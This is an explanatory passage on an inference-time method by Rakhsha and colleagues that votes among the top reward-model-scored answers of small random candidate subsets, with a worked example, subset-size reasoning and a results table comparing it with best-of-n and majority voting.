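For questions with a definite final answer, Rakhsha and colleagues use voting to reduce the influence of any single high score. Their method draws thousands of small random subsets from the candidates, finds the highest-scoring candidate in each, and returns the final answer that appears most often among them. It requires no further answers or gradings and adds negligible computation.

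Suppose best-of-n returns the right answer 45% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 10% of the time. With enough candidates, the vote will nearly always go to the right answer. But if best-of-n returns one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35%, the vote will nearly always go to that wrong answer. Voting removes the luck of a particular draw but strengthens the effect of any steady preference in the reward model.

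The subsets have to be small. If each had as many draws as there are candidates, the top scorer would be in about 63% of them and win every time it appeared, so the vote would only repeat the original choice. A subset size equal to the square root of the number of candidates works well, or about 11 for 128 candidates. Small subsets also give less weight to the highest scores, where reward models can be least reliable.

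The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of test, language model and reward model. The table compares it at 128 candidates with best-of-n and with an ordinary majority vote, which ignores the reward scores.

| Test and language model | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Vote among subset winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 52.2% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
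| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 60.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Common-sense questions, Qwen2.5 3B | 77.7% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

With Llama, a plain majority vote achieves most of the improvement, so much of the gain comes from no longer relying on a single top score. With Gemma, the reward scores add more than voting alone. On the common-sense questions, the method does no better than best-of-n. It also cannot choose among essays or other open-ended texts, because no two give the same answer and so there are no matching answers to count.
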